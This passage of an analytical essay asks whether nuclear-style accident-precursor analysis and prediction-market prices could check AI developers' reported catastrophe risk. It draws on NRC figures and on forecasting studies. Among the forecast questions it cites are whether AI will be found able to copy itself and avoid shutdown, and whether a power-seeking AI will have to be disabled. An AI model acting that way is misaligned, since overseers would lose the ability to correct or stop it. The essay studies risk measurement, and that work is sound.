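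The method starts with the reports that plants must file when something goes wrong. A government laboratory screens out about 85% of them. For each of the rest, an analyst takes a computer model of that plant. The model contains event trees, which set out the combinations of failures that would damage the core, with a probability for each failure. The analyst changes the model to match what happened, setting the probability of each failure that occurred to 1, leaving equipment that was still available at its usual chance of failing, and allowing for the crew's chances of repairing or working around the damage. Adding up the probabilities of all the routes to core damage gives the conditional core-damage probability, which is P(*C* given *A*) for that event.

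A simplified example shows the arithmetic. A reactor loses its outside power supply. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails 2% of the time, and if both fail, the crew has a 5% chance of not restoring power soon enough. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage is

1 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000. If one generator was already out for repair, it becomes

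1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. The initial event is the same, but it is fifty times as dangerous.

Real cases differ even more. Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives an estimate of 4 in a million for South Texas 1's loss of outside power in July 2024. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives an estimate 500 times as high, 2 in 1,000, for Catawba 2, which lost outside power in a storm in 1996 while an emergency generator was unavailable. The ratio is rough because the plants are different and the models improved in between. But a contract on "a loss of outside power at a US reactor" would have paid $1 in both cases. Similarly, a contract on a billion-dollar cyberattack would pay the same whether good defences contained the attack or it stopped only because the attackers lost interest.

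The programme also scores faults that caused no accident. If a safety system was broken for three months but was never needed, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over those months. The most serious recent case is Davis-Besse in Ohio, where inspectors found in 2002 that leaking coolant had damaged the head of the reactor vessel. This damage and other faults at the plant had together raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000.

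Anthropic had a fault of this kind when its bioweapon filters failed to cover contractors' conversations for almost a year. To score it as the NRC would, an analyst would need to know how many contractors might have wanted to build a weapon, how much an unfiltered model would have helped them, and how often someone with that help would succeed. No operating record exists for any of these.

Sattison explains that nuclear plants' compliance with reporting rules is almost complete because the law requires reports, the NRC has permanent inspectors at every site, and the penalties for hiding an event are severe. The analysts could also build on a comprehensive assessment of reactor risk from 1975, and by the time they analysed the events of 1994, they had 75 plant-specific models covering more than 100 reactors. Regular tests of pumps and generators supply failure rates. AI developers now have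 some duty to report, but they replace their models every few months, and there is no agreed list of the steps that lead from a break-in to a catastrophe, or a failure rate for each step.

Even the nuclear models have gaps. The NRC leaves security-related reports out of the programme, so its numbers cover equipment and operators but not attackers, who respond to defences. Most of its plant models still omit fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to assess those separately. Core damage is also only a precursor to a public disaster. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

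The results also suggest that counting incidents is a limited way to measure risk. Hunter reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, of which two carried about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. The price of a contract on the number of AI incidents in a year could likewise depend mostly on events that hardly affect the risk.

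### Why better questions barely settle the argument

Without plant models, P(*C* given *A*) has to come from people's judgement, and people who have studied AI risk closely disagree about it enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, most of whom its funder and the effective altruism community had recommended. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

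Neither the sceptics nor the concerned participants changed their forecasts much. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

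The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, while the concerned group would find a "no" reassuring. But for the median pair of participants, the answer could be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities looked even less useful, although the platforms list plenty of both.

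The institute suggests that this may be unavoidable, because if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less. Another reason is that the two sides mostly agreed about the early steps. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

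This is discouraging for a market. Both groups could accept 12 cents as a fair price for the cyberattack contract. A sceptic at 0.12% would then have to put P(*C* given *A*) at 1% or less, while a concerned expert at 20% could give it almost any value, so the price would not settle their disagreement. The forecasts predate the break-ins of 2026, which were demonstrations of a sort, and the sceptics may have changed their estimates since.

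In a more systematic search by the same institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024, *Conditional Trees*) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They wrote 75 questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their estimate of extinction risk. Each question's score is the share of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average, so a question whose answer removed all of it would score 100%.

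| Question | Where it came from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many citizens out of money, voting, travel or housing, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| A power-seeking AI has to be disabled at a cost of over $5 million, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Success of a project to align very advanced AI | Forecasting platform | 0.28% |
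| A computer passes a well-known version of the Turing test | Forecasting platform | 0.27% |

Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. It is therefore worth choosing precursors carefully, though even the best score is low. The top question requires both mass deaths and a failed response. This excludes cases where an incident frightens people into fixing the problem, which is probably part of why an answer would be so informative.

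These are poor questions for an exchange. A contract that runs to 2050 would tie up money for decades. The question on shutting out citizens has a usable deadline but extreme thresholds, such as freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year, so its price would be very low, in the range where longshot bias is worst. The scores are also shaky because they come from eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk, who were estimating very small probabilities and sometimes had no more than a minute per question.

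### What 272 experts expect by 2030

A larger and more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher numbers. It used the Delphi method, in which 272 experts answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030, each rating only risks in their own field. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy.

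The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carry on as they are. The averages were highest for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, both averages fell to 12%. Three other risks also stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

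A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, 46 times the 0.1% reported by the developer in the running example, but the two figures are hardly comparable. The experts were considering the whole industry, and their definition includes losses as small as $100 billion. That is only ten times the usual estimate of the damage from the NotPetya worm, which did not threaten civilisation. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments, which required 800 million deaths rather than one million, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

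Saeri and colleagues present their percentages as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They did not ask for the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and adding the percentages would not give it because the risks overlap. The experts may have pictured different routes to the same threshold and taken "pragmatic" to mean different precautions. People who have chosen to study a danger may also overrate it. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but this means that where their estimate is 20%, the platform's could be as low as 2%.

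The definition of catastrophe may be the most useful part for checking developers' reported risk. A billion-dollar attack is far more likely to grow into a $100 billion one than to end in extinction, so a developer's P(*C* given *A*) can't be interpreted until the developer says which catastrophe it covers. If a regulator were concerned with $100 billion losses, traders could price that risk directly where the law allowed, because people could still collect after such a loss. This would remove much of the difficulty of inferring the risk from precursors, except for the worst outcomes, which no contract can pay on.

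### Can the market still catch an inconsistent developer?

Defenders of the check have a good reply to these objections. The inequality uses the developer's own P(*C* given *A*), so the market price doesn't have to measure the risk of catastrophe. In the running example, the developer's figures are inconsistent with the price, whatever the true link between the precursor and catastrophe.

The reply is correct, but a developer's estimates can be consistent with the market price and still be wrong. A developer that reports a risk of 0.1% and puts P(*C* given *A*) at 0.5% passes the check easily, since those figures imply a minimum risk of only 0.06%. If the true conditional probability is 10%, the risk is at least 1.2%, twelve times what the developer reported, and the check doesn't reveal the error.

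Related contracts make it harder for a developer to understate risk consistently, because each one adds another estimate that may conflict with the rest. Suppose the regulator also lists a contract on an attack that does at least $10 billion of damage, and it trades at 3 cents. Every such attack is also a billion-dollar attack, so the two prices imply that a quarter of billion-dollar attacks reach $10 billion. The developer might well concede a 10% chance of catastrophe after the larger attack, because a lower figure would sound absurd. That alone puts the minimum risk at 0.3%, three times the reported figure. It also means that P(*C* given *A*) for the smaller attack must be at least 2.5% (a quarter of 10%), not the 0.5% that the developer gave.

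The nuclear industry has run a similar test. One aim of the precursor programme was to check the published risk assessments for individual plants. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, reports that incidents from 1969 to 1979 implied between 1.3 and 3.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, while the plants' assessments averaged about 0.3. The rate implied by incidents was therefore about four to twelve times the assessed rate, similar to the sixfold gap in the running example.

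The nuclear industry's own safety institute reviewed the first version of the precursor estimate and concluded that it was thirty times too high. The reviewers argued that the analysis misdescribed real equipment, gave operators too little credit for improvising, and included some irrelevant failures. They also counted the expected benefit of repairs made after past accidents, and extended the operating record into 1982 without adding the precursors from those later years. Dividing the original estimate by thirty gives about 0.06 to 0.15 per 1,000 reactor-years, lower than even the plants' own assessments.

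Minogue, who ran the NRC's research office, took a middle position. He said the two sets of figures were "not inconsistent" if one left out the three worst incidents, on the assumption that repairs had dealt with them. One of those three was Three Mile Island, where the core had been damaged. Everyone involved could reconcile the numbers by changing an assumption about how incidents lead to accidents, and a developer could do the same when a market price conflicted with its reported risk. Minogue also thought the core-damage frequency was the least reliable result of the exercise, because it was furthest from anything observed. Even the failure rate for one important backup system was estimated from only eight events.

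The NRC's analysts worked from past incidents, so the industry could always reply that it had since fixed the cause. A market would have an advantage here, because its current price already reflects any fixes that traders know about and believe in. The reply is therefore much weaker when the fixes were meant to prevent the precursor, though a developer can still claim to have made the precursor less likely to lead to anything worse.

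According to Minogue, the precursor data were most reliable for identifying events that could have led to severe core damage, and the programme listed the 52 most significant from about 19,400 reports. Inspectors could act on that list without agreeing on the total risk. A gap between a price and a developer's figures could be useful in the same way, by helping a regulator find the assumption behind the developer's low number. If the developer assumes that governments would react quickly to a cyberattack, for instance, the regulator can ask which government would do what, and how fast.

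The nuclear dispute was never resolved. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident. If the rate were 1.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be about half a percent. At 0.3 per 1,000, it would be about 30%. Either the precursor estimate was too high from the start, or the repairs worked. Forty years of operation can't show which explanation is right, and the two would have opposite implications for how much to trust a precursor.
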